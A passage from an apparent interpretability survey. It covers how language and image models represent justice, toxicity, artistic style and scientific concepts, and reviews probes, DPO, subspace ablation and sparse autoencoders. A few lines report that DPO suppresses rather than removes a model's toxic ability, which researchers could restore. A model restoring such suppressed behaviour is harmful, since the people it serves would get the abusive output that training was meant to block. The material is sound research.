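Transfer is harder to interpret when people disagree about what is just. A direction learned from cases about wills might fail on the question of whether an elderly murderer who is no longer dangerous should stay in prison. The central issue there is what the murderer deserves, and equality has little bearing on it. The failure could mean that the model has several separate concepts of justice rather than none.

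To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers need a specific prediction. Adding a "just" direction would probably make the model approve of all three wills, but so would adding a "good" direction. If the researchers have found a direction for equality, removing it should make the model less critical of leaving everything to the child who worked. It should affect the model's criticism of leaving everything to the favourite much less, because doing so also violates desert.

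Labels on neurons can't replace this test. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about 5% of the neurons their software picked out on 54 moral prompts had descriptions related to ethics. They point out that this doesn't mean ethics plays a small role in the answers. The model's verdicts also varied across 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means that one other person dies. It recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, so a test with the three wills would need many more answers to each prompt.

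A single direction also can't distinguish a case where nothing is at stake from one with strong considerations on both sides. If equality adds 3 to the score of the farmer's equal will and desert subtracts 3, the total is 0, the same as for a soup recipe. Reblitz-Richardson looked for signs of such conflicts with probes for 15 kinds of dilemma, including one where a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself, but with only 16 training pairs per dilemma, much of it could be noise. It would be more convincing to find directions for equality and desert separately, then show that both are strongly active on the farmer's will and neither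 is active on the recipe.

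## Toxicity

"Toxicity" is mainly a term from content moderation. Its most influential definition comes from Perspective, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores comments from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers have used it to label datasets, filter training text and grade language models, so most studies of toxicity inside models depend on it at some point. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

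### Profanity, insults, hatred and harm

Perspective also scores narrower categories separately, and datasets of labelled comments use similar categories. Trustwise's *Toxicity* gives typical definitions: profanity is swearing or other obscene language, an insult is a negative comment about a person or group, and a threat states an intention to hurt someone. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. Harm depends on what a message does to someone, whatever words it uses.

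| Message | Profanity | Insult | Hatred | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a great fucking idea." | yes | no | no | no |
| A witness tells a court which slur the attacker shouted | yes | no | no | no |
| "Lovely shop. It would be a shame if it burned down." | no | no | no | yes |
| "Don't tell your mum about our chats", from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old | no | no | no | yes |
| The same words from her older sister, who is planning a surprise present | no | no | no | no |

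Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be rude and also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators accepted either. The threat to the shopkeeper is polite but could well make the shopkeeper leave, so it is toxic only under the instructions. A probe trained on the annotators' labels would learn the definition in the instructions.

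*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses an invented request for secrecy to show that the same words can be harmful or harmless depending on the conversation. Perspective scores each text on its own, so it can't distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one. A language model given the whole conversation could distinguish them.

The claim in Jigsaw's definition that toxic comments are likely to make readers leave a discussion is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

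### Whose judgement the labels record

People's judgments about which comments are toxic vary with their identity and experience. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Tuning classifiers to individual raters improved accuracy by 86% on average. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that conservatives and people with more racist attitudes were less likely than other annotators to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

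Classifiers learn what counts as toxic from their training data. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive, so at least part of the bias came from the labelling.

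Slurs cause a similar problem when members of the targeted group use them about themselves. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes harmless uses such as "We fought hard for queer rights" alongside attacks that use the same word. Four classifiers got only about 18–40% of the harmless uses right, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Newer systems still often fail to separate harmful sentences from harmless ones that look similar. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on ranking the harmful sentences above the harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

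Toxicity scores also depend on the tool and its version. *Whispering Experts* (2024) compared publicly available classifiers with Perspective and found that the closest match had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both tools label about half of the texts toxic, a kappa of 0.66 means that they disagree on roughly one text in six. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, so the score for the same text could change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that studies use to elicit toxic continuations, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

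A probe trained on annotators' toxicity labels reproduces their biases. If annotators marked text as toxic because of its dialect, the direction that best fits their labels will partly represent dialect, and removing that direction could make a model worse at writing in that dialect.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for representations of toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model. They first trained a linear probe on a Jigsaw collection of 561,808 comments. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and it was 94% accurate on held-out comments.

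This shows that the information is there, but not which parts of the model produce toxic text. The researchers therefore compared the probe's direction with the model's own weights. From the fixed vectors $w_j$ that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, they took the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. To read a vector as vocabulary, they applied the logit lens to it, calculating

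$$\text{score}(t) = u_t \cdot w_j$$

for every token $t$, where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score that token as the next word. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron makes more likely when it is active.

Many of the vectors promoted swear words. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". GPT-2 therefore seems to represent several kinds of toxicity. People might also use the last group of words to condemn abuse, so a vector that promotes them does not necessarily represent abuse itself. When Lee and colleagues reduced the 128 vectors to a few main directions, one mostly promoted words about sex and women's bodies. They attribute this to the dataset and the model. Removing that direction could affect medical text about breast cancer as well as sexist jokes.

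To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, the researchers gave GPT-2 the 1,199 most provocative openings in RealToxicityPrompts and subtracted one vector at the last layer. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, rose from 21.7 to 23.6 with the probe's direction and to 23.3 with the neuron's vector. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

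GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Subtracting the neuron's vector changed the completion to "work", which counts as a success for the intervention even though "You are such a piece of work" is still an insult.

### Preference training

Developers usually reduce toxicity by training the whole model. Lee and colleagues used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, $y_+$ being the preferred one and $y_-$ the other. For a prompt $x$, it minimises

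$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages large departures from the original. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the toxic one less likely.

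About 6,000 of the 24,576 available training pairs were enough to lower GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons were activated less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they restored the toxic behaviour.

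Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. In the original model, they set these neurons to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.335, from 0.545 to 0.210. Changing only the 256 neurons closest to the probe lowered it by 0.080, or 24% of the full effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

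Most of the effect was spread over the rest of the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52–58% of neurons added less to the toxic direction and the others added more, but the reductions were larger in total. Some of the reduction came from neurons whose vectors point away from the toxic direction and that became more active. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction had fallen, toxicity fell further than with DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

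The toxic vectors had barely changed in any of the four models, which supports the claim that DPO leaves them in place. These results contradict the simpler explanation that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. Under either explanation, polite output is poor evidence that a model has lost its representation of toxicity. Similarly, the toxic persona feature was present in GPT-4o before bad training data strengthened it.

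### Toxic subspaces

If many neurons contribute to toxicity, removing a few vectors should reduce it only slightly. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic vectors and found that toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They argue that the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same toxic output. A neuron whose vector points away from toxicity can also contribute to it, because a negative activation reverses the vector.

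Duan and colleagues looked for a toxic subspace by running 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through each model and finding the main directions of difference at every layer. In the Qwen model, directions from the middle layers mostly decoded into swear words, while those from the first and last layers decoded into unrelated words. Some directions were nearly identical in neighbouring layers, with cosine similarities close to 1, but others differed considerably. Adding a direction from a middle layer to the activations at early and late layers made those activations decode into swear words too. The researchers concluded that the layers share several toxic directions.

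To choose these directions, they pooled the candidates from all layers and scored each by how many of its top tokens appeared on a list of bad words. They kept the high scorers and reduced them to a few perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$. They then edited the matrix $W$ through which each MLP writes to the residual stream:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow (I - P)\,W$$

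Here $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace, and $I$ is the identity matrix. After the edit, the MLPs' outputs have no component in that subspace.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object that directions found by comparing toxic and non-toxic text may predict toxicity without causing it. The probe that subtracted noise from a concept's strength is a simple example of how this can happen. They instead measured which changes to the last layer would make toxic output more likely. They had the model continue 2,000 openings and used a classifier to score each full continuation. A token counted as toxic if deleting it lowered the score enough. For each toxic token $y$, they calculated the gradient

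$$g = \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)$$

which is the direction in which a small change to the activation $h$ raises the token's probability fastest. The main directions among these gradients form the toxic subspace. With $P$ now standing for the projection onto that subspace, the model replaces each activation as it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h - \beta P h$$

If the only toxic direction were $(1, 0)$ and $\beta$ were 0.5, an activation of $(4, 3)$ would become $(2, 3)$. Singh and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for Mistral 7B because perplexity rose sharply when $\beta$ exceeded about 0.7.

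Both studies used openings from RealToxicityPrompts and the same open classifier, Detoxify, to score the results.

| Method | Model | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | Qwen3 8B | 0.452 → 0.253 | 10.6 → 11.4 |
| Shared subspace | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 → 0.245 | 9.7 → 11.2 |
| Shared subspace | Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 → 0.228 | 15.8 → 17.4 |
| Gradient subspace | Mistral 7B | 0.504 → 0.314 | 7.7 → 9.2 |
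| Gradient subspace | GPT-J 6B | 0.509 → 0.362 | 13.4 → 15.3 |
| Gradient subspace | GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 → 0.539 | 30.0 → 30.2 |

The choice of directions matters. When Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace of the same size from Qwen3 8B, toxicity rose slightly to 0.462, and perplexity rose to 13.8, more than after removing the toxic subspace. But a much simpler method, in which the model checks its own answer, did slightly better on this model than removing the toxic subspace, reducing toxicity to 0.243 and leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

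Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium is too small for their gradient method to control its features. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues had nearly halved the same model's toxicity by subtracting one probe direction at the same layer. The gradient method may have found the wrong directions there.

It is also unclear whether either subspace represents toxicity or mostly bad language. Duan and colleagues ranked their directions with a list of bad words, although they note that another signal could replace it. The gradient method leans the same way for a mathematical reason. If the token scores are a linear function of the last layer's activation, the gradient works out to

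$$g = u_y - \sum_t p_t\, u_t$$

or the toxic token's own output vector minus the average output vector of the tokens that the model expected. The subspace therefore consists largely of directions towards particular words. They do cause the model to write those words, but the same calculation would find directions for the names of vegetables. A polite threat would contribute little to the subspace, since deleting any one word of "It would be a shame if it burned down" might leave the rest just as threatening.

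A subspace also applies the same correction to every input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, consider a single direction too coarse because toxic language takes many forms. They build a new steering vector for each input from the labelled examples most similar to it, and apply it to attention heads that seem both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Formally, they look for heads with a high value of

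$$P\big(\text{toxic with the head's signal, and not toxic without it}\big)$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the method estimates a lower bound from recorded activations, under assumptions about what else affects the heads. It reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods it was compared with. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) estimates how changes to the prompt's input vectors would affect the output's toxicity, then moves those vectors to make the output less toxic. It doesn't store a toxic direction.

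### Toxic text in pretraining

Another way to make a model less toxic is to remove toxic text before training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that has seen more toxic text would be easier to detoxify afterwards. Their reasoning starts from superposition, in which features share space by overlapping. They measured a feature's overlap with the others as

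$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i}\, |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. In a toy transformer with 12 features in four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with another one, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in filtered text, its direction may overlap with unrelated features, and removing it would then damage them too.

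To test this in a larger model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same clean web text and added posts from the internet forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then trained a probe on each attention head with 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, but more of them reached high accuracy.

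Steering had a much larger effect. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Both models continued prompts from ToxiGen, and Perspective scored the toxicity of the continuations, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering away from toxicity | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
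|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model under strong steering. The figure of 2.6 is less impressive given the loss of 3.23, which means nearly twice the perplexity of the unsteered model. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

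The toxic text helped with DPO as well as steering. After DPO, the toxicity score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan text. These are small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, so the best share of toxic text could be quite different for a larger model.

The table fits the overlap explanation less well than the main result does. If the toxic direction overlapped less with other features in the model trained on 4chan text, the same steering should have damaged that model less, but medium and strong steering raised its loss more. This may be because the method multiplies each steering vector by how much the head's activations normally vary along it, so "strong" could mean a larger push in a model whose activations vary more with toxicity. Measuring the overlap directly in Olmo-1B would help, but would require a list of the model's other features.

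The 4chan posts may also have taught the model more about the forum's vocabulary than about what makes a remark abusive. Researchers could test this with HateCheck's pairs, in which both the attack and the harmless sentence contain a slur. If a probe on the 4chan-trained model ranked the attack above the harmless sentence more often than a probe on the clean model did, the posts would have taught the model something about abuse beyond its vocabulary.

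## Artistic style

An artist's style is hard to separate from the artist's usual subjects, just as toxicity is hard to separate from swear words. Roughly, a picture's content is what it shows, and its style is how it shows it. A photograph, a watercolour and a mosaic of the same cat have the same content but different styles.

*LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) makes an artist's style measurable by defining it as the part of a model's internal representation that stays the same across the artist's work while the subjects vary. This definition works well for a painter who used the same thick brushstrokes on faces, fruit and fields, but it is harder to apply in other cases.

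In a Cubist portrait, the sitter is the content and the fractured planes are the style. But the style also moves the sitter's eyes and nose, so a measure of content based on which shapes appear where would also show a change in content.

Claude Monet painted his water-lily pond about 250 times. If all the reference pictures come from this series, they share the pond as well as the brushwork, and both count as style under the definition. Panda and colleagues therefore require reference pictures with varied subjects.

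That requirement doesn't help with René Magritte, who painted in a plain, realistic manner. People recognise his work largely by its bowler hats, green apples and impossible scenes. Under the definition, a bowler hat would be part of his style if it appeared in enough of his pictures, but a stricter definition that excluded all subject matter would leave little to distinguish his work.

Music allows cleaner comparisons of style than painting does, because many performers record the same piece. *Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* describes a method that uses labels identifying the piece to split a music generator's activations into one part for the piece and another for the performance. Painters rarely paint the same scene, so researchers who study pictures have to average over many subjects.

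### The Gram matrix

An older account, which Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats style as the correlations between features across an image. It uses an image classifier, in which each feature has an activation at every position in the picture. If $F_{ip}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$, the *Gram matrix* has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\, F_{jp}$$

An entry is large when two features tend to be active in the same places. Suppose a picture has three positions, and the features for "yellow" and "curved stroke" both have an activation of 1 at the first two and 0 at the last. Their entry is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. It would also be 2 if they were active together at any other two positions. If the two features are never active in the same place, every product is 0 and so is the entry.

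The order of the positions doesn't affect the sum, so rearranging the activations leaves this measure unchanged. (Cutting up and rearranging the picture itself would also alter the features near the cuts.) Two pictures can therefore match in style while showing different things in different places. Style transfer uses this by changing a photograph until its Gram matrices resemble a painting's, while keeping some of its other activations close to their original values. *StyleBank* (2017) uses an autoencoder for content and separate filters for style, so the separation between them is built into the network.

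The Gram matrix works well for palette, texture and brushwork, but it can't capture composition. The Japanese printmaker Hiroshige often placed a large object in the foreground and cropped it at the edge of the picture. Many people would consider this part of his style, but the Gram matrix doesn't represent it.

### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

A Gram matrix describes a finished picture. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on diffusion models to find out what the models represent while making a picture. The training is much the same as for language models, but it uses positions in an image grid instead of tokens. In the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the grid is 8 by 8, with 1,280 numbers at each position.

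The main complication is that a diffusion model may run the same network 50 times to make one picture, and the activations change as the noise disappears. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used 200,000 prompts to train separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three dictionaries have different entries, however, so a feature in one has no definite counterpart in the others.

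Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained one dictionary on whole sequences of activations. They recorded six steps and found that a linear formula could predict about two-thirds of the variance in the later activations from the step before. An ordinary SAE would spend much of its dictionary on this repeated information. They therefore kept the first activation and replaced each later one, $h_t$, with the part that the formula failed to predict:

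$$r_t = h_t - (W_t\, h_{t-1} + b_t)$$

After this change, 64% of the features acted mainly at one point in the process, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the raw sequences.

Another problem is that many features are never active. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found that over 99% of features were inactive when they first trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. A few directions accounted for most of the variance in the model's activations. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally cut the share of inactive features to below 30%.

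Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this problem. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two image generators that can work in a single step. One SAE reproduced 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

### Layout first, style later

Tinaz and colleagues used their three sets of SAEs to find out when a picture's layout and style are settled. They labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active. They then used the features active at a given step to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the final picture. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual regions by the total area the two regions cover.

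At the first step, the score was already about 0.26, which means an overlap of about 41% for two regions of equal size. The model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that step. The predictions improved little after the middle of the process.

The researchers tested whether the features affect the picture by trying to make a bee, a book or a dog appear in only one quarter of it. They also added features for a cartoon look, paintings and beach scenes across the whole picture.

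| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Adding a "style" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40%) | The object moves | The layout changes, but the style doesn't appear |
| Middle (next 40%) | The object stays put, with some distortion | The style appears and the layout stays the same |
| Final (last 20%) | Small details change | Small changes in texture |

In one middle-stage picture, strengthening "book" in a corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book in place.

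The evidence is stronger for layout than for style. Only two of the three features concern style, since the third, a beach with sea and sand, is content. The researchers also chose these features by hand at the middle step and found counterparts for the other steps by comparing labels. The labels are lists of objects, so they are a poor guide to style. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from adding the wrong feature.

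Yeung and colleagues' method could avoid this matching. They changed the prompt at one of four known steps during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Switching the prompt from "photograph" to "watercolour" in the same way would show when style features become active.

Parts of the network at different depths may also control different aspects of an image. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a study of a generator that needs only one step, hypothesises that one block determines composition and a later one produces colours and textures.

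A style feature may not work on every picture, even when it is used at a suitable stage. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime feature in FLUX.1 that changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They steered only during the first five of seven steps because steering throughout produced visible flaws. A general representation of anime style should be able to turn a person into an anime character, so this feature may represent something narrower, such as the difference between anime and other cartoons.

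### Style profiles

LouvreSAE instead steers the generator's input, the CLIP image vector from which Kandinsky 2.2 draws a picture. Panda and colleagues trained an SAE with 20,480 features on the CLIP vectors of about 5.2 million images, many of them artworks. To help label a feature, they added it to a picture of a plain white sphere, which shows the feature's effect on texture and brushwork without a distracting subject.

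They then built a *style profile* for each artist from 40 pictures. The profile includes every feature that is active in at least 60% of the pictures. Each feature's strength is its average activation when active, multiplied by a constant. The SAE's decoder turns the profile into a vector. To restyle a picture, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the picture's CLIP vector.

The profiles can distinguish similar painters. Cézanne and Renoir share many features, for example, but "thick brushwork" is stronger in Cézanne's profile.

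Under the 60% rule, a pond feature would count as part of Monet's style if 26 of his 40 pictures showed ponds, but not if 20 did. The rule would also exclude a kind of brushstroke that he used in only half of the pictures.

The table compares LouvreSAE with three other methods and with a general-purpose SAE in the same system. The style error measures the difference between Gram matrices, and the content error measures the difference between activations at matching positions. The CLIP score measures how well the result matches the words "A painting in [artist's name] signature style".

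| Method | Style error (×10⁻⁵, lower is better) | Content error (lower is better) | CLIP style score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LouvreSAE | 1.73 | 35.0 | 0.27 |
| General-purpose SAE | 2.18 | 37.3 | 0.21 |
| InstantStyle | 2.48 | 22.9 | 0.25 |
| StyleShot | 3.74 | 29.2 | 0.25 |
| B-LoRA | 16.3 | 42.5 | 0.21 |

LouvreSAE has the best style scores but changes the content more than InstantStyle and StyleShot do. Panda and colleagues argue that this is partly a strength, because their method also transfers layout features, as in their examples for Hiroshige and the illustrator Arthur Rackham. Their argument is reasonable, but the table can't support it, because the Gram matrix doesn't measure layout and the content error increases when the layout changes.

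The results also raise a question about defining style by consistency. Both style scores improved when the researchers lowered the consistency threshold from 60% to 40%, and worsened when they raised it to 80%. If the most consistent features were the purest style, we might expect a stricter threshold to help. But a stricter threshold also leaves fewer features in the profile, so the worse scores could reflect a smaller intervention.

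Xu and colleagues tested single features on changes to one object, such as making a dress red. To find a feature, they used an image-text model similar to CLIP to compare a written request with the image patches that activate each feature most. A search for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses, so they tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the request's vector. This improved the results with all 15 dictionaries they tested for each generator. Across 1,000 cases, the best dictionaries achieved 78–86% of the improvement produced by a direction calculated from pictures with and without the desired change. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same image-text model to choose the feature, pick the best steering strength and score the result.

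Colours, textures and patterns were easier to change than an object's shape or state, such as whether an umbrella is open. A single direction may therefore capture a painter's palette but not the geometry of a Cubist face.

### Concepts that generators omit or exaggerate

Steering can only bring out what a generator is able to draw. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for gaps in four generators trained on LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images. They took 10,000 of these images and had each generator draw a new picture from every caption. An SAE with 32,000 features, trained on a separate image model called DINOv2, then measured what the real and generated pictures contained. For each feature $k$, they calculated

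$$\delta_k = \text{sigmoid}\big(\bar z_k^{\,\text{generated}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{real}}\big)$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average activation. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The researchers called a concept suppressed if $\delta_k$ was below 0.1, which requires the average activation to be about 2.2 lower in the generated pictures, and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four models suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them. The pattern was similar in two versions of Stable Diffusion (correlation 0.82) but less so between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two models (0.41 and 0.46). Rare concepts tended to show the largest differences, which suggests that scarce training examples explain many of the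 differences.

Incomplete captions could explain other cases of suppression. If the caption of a DVD photo gives only the film's title, a generator may reasonably draw a scene from the film, and the disc will count as suppressed. This can't explain every case, because the generators also left out white backgrounds that the caption specified.

The study's results matter for style, even though it didn't look at painters and DINOv2 may be a poor detector of brushwork. If a generator puts the same dark shadow under every animal, that shadow is part of the generator's style by Panda and colleagues' definition, and it could turn up in an imitation of any painter.

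### What a "Van Gogh" direction represents

A direction that makes pictures look like Van Gogh's could represent his *manner* of painting, such as thick, swirling strokes and strong yellows and blues. It could represent a few *famous works*, in which case it might add stars and cypresses to a picture of a kitchen. Or it could represent his *name* and be active for any prompt that mentions him, including one for a photograph of the queue outside the Van Gogh Museum.

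A model's representation of an artist's style may partly reflect his famous works, because Bohacek and colleagues found that generators sometimes reproduce templates from their training images almost exactly. LouvreSAE's profiles may also reflect the artist's name, even though LouvreSAE builds them from pictures. Captions of his paintings usually include his name, so CLIP's vector for a picture may partly encode it, as with Spider-Man.

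Removal tests provide some evidence. Xu and colleagues tried to remove ten styles, including Van Gogh's, from pictures of eight subjects, such as cats, horses and buildings. For each style, they chose the one feature whose share of the total activation was highest compared with the other styles. Whenever this feature's activation $z$ exceeded its average across the ten styles, they replaced it with

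$$z' = -m z$$

where $m$ is its average activation on pictures in the target style. If $m$ is 0.5, an activation of 4 becomes −2. Plain removal would set it to 0, so this method also pushes the picture away from the style.

A classifier then judged whether the style was still there. The table shows how often it no longer recognised the style.

| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
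| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Pencil drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
| Watercolour | 67.5% | 50% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Average | 53.8% | 44.0% |

Using a feature for a different style gave averages of only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the choice of feature matters. For each generator, these results come from the dictionary that removed the most style while keeping other styles and objects at least 90% recognisable on average. Some dictionaries removed more style but did much more damage. One for Nitro reached 86%, but the classifier then recognised only about half of the pictures in other styles.

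The low figures don't show that a generator lacks a style. Pop Art was easy to remove from Nitro but almost impossible to remove from SANA-Sprint, possibly because Nitro's dictionary has a single entry for it and SANA-Sprint's has several.

The Van Gogh result in SANA-Sprint is evidence that the feature doesn't represent his famous works, since a feature for *The Starry Night* would probably not have worked on pictures of cats and horses. But the feature could still represent his name rather than his manner, because the generator drew these pictures in response to requests for his style. Researchers could check this by describing the brushwork and colours in the prompt without naming him. The feature should stay active only if it represents his manner.

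It would also help to test the direction on subjects that weren't used to find it. For Van Gogh, researchers could find a direction using only landscapes and then apply it to a laptop. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did something similar with hair colour in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They left certain combinations of hair, eyes and setting out of their training prompts, but could still produce those combinations by editing the prompt's vector.

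The target style can also remain visible after the classifier's label changes. Xu and colleagues could still see brushwork, mosaic tiles or an etched look in some of the pictures that the classifier no longer assigned to that style.

An existing classifier for the same 50 styles recognised fewer than 10% of the two generators' pictures correctly, so they had to train their own. A classifier trained on a generator's own pictures got 67–78% right, but one trained on the other generator's pictures got only 51–53%. The same style name apparently produces a different look in each generator. Removing "Van Gogh" from SANA-Sprint therefore removes that model's version of his style, which may differ from his actual paintings.

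## Scientific facts and phenomena

No instrument measures how closely a picture resembles a Van Gogh, but a radar gun can measure how fast a ball is moving. With scientific concepts, researchers can compare a model's activations with measurements, databases and equations that don't depend on the model. What they should compare depends on which of three things they think the model represents:

- The *vocabulary* of a science, such as the link between "gravity" and "falling". The evidence is a feature that responds to the topic in many wordings.
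- A *quantity or state*, such as the speed of a particular ball. A probe has to predict measured values in new cases, and do so better than a probe on the model's input.
- A *mechanism*, such as the way that speed, angle and gravity determine where a ball lands. Changing one quantity inside the model has to change its prediction by the amount that the physical law requires.

A dictionary contains the vocabulary and a speedometer shows a quantity, but neither can predict where a ball will land.

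### Places and distances in language models

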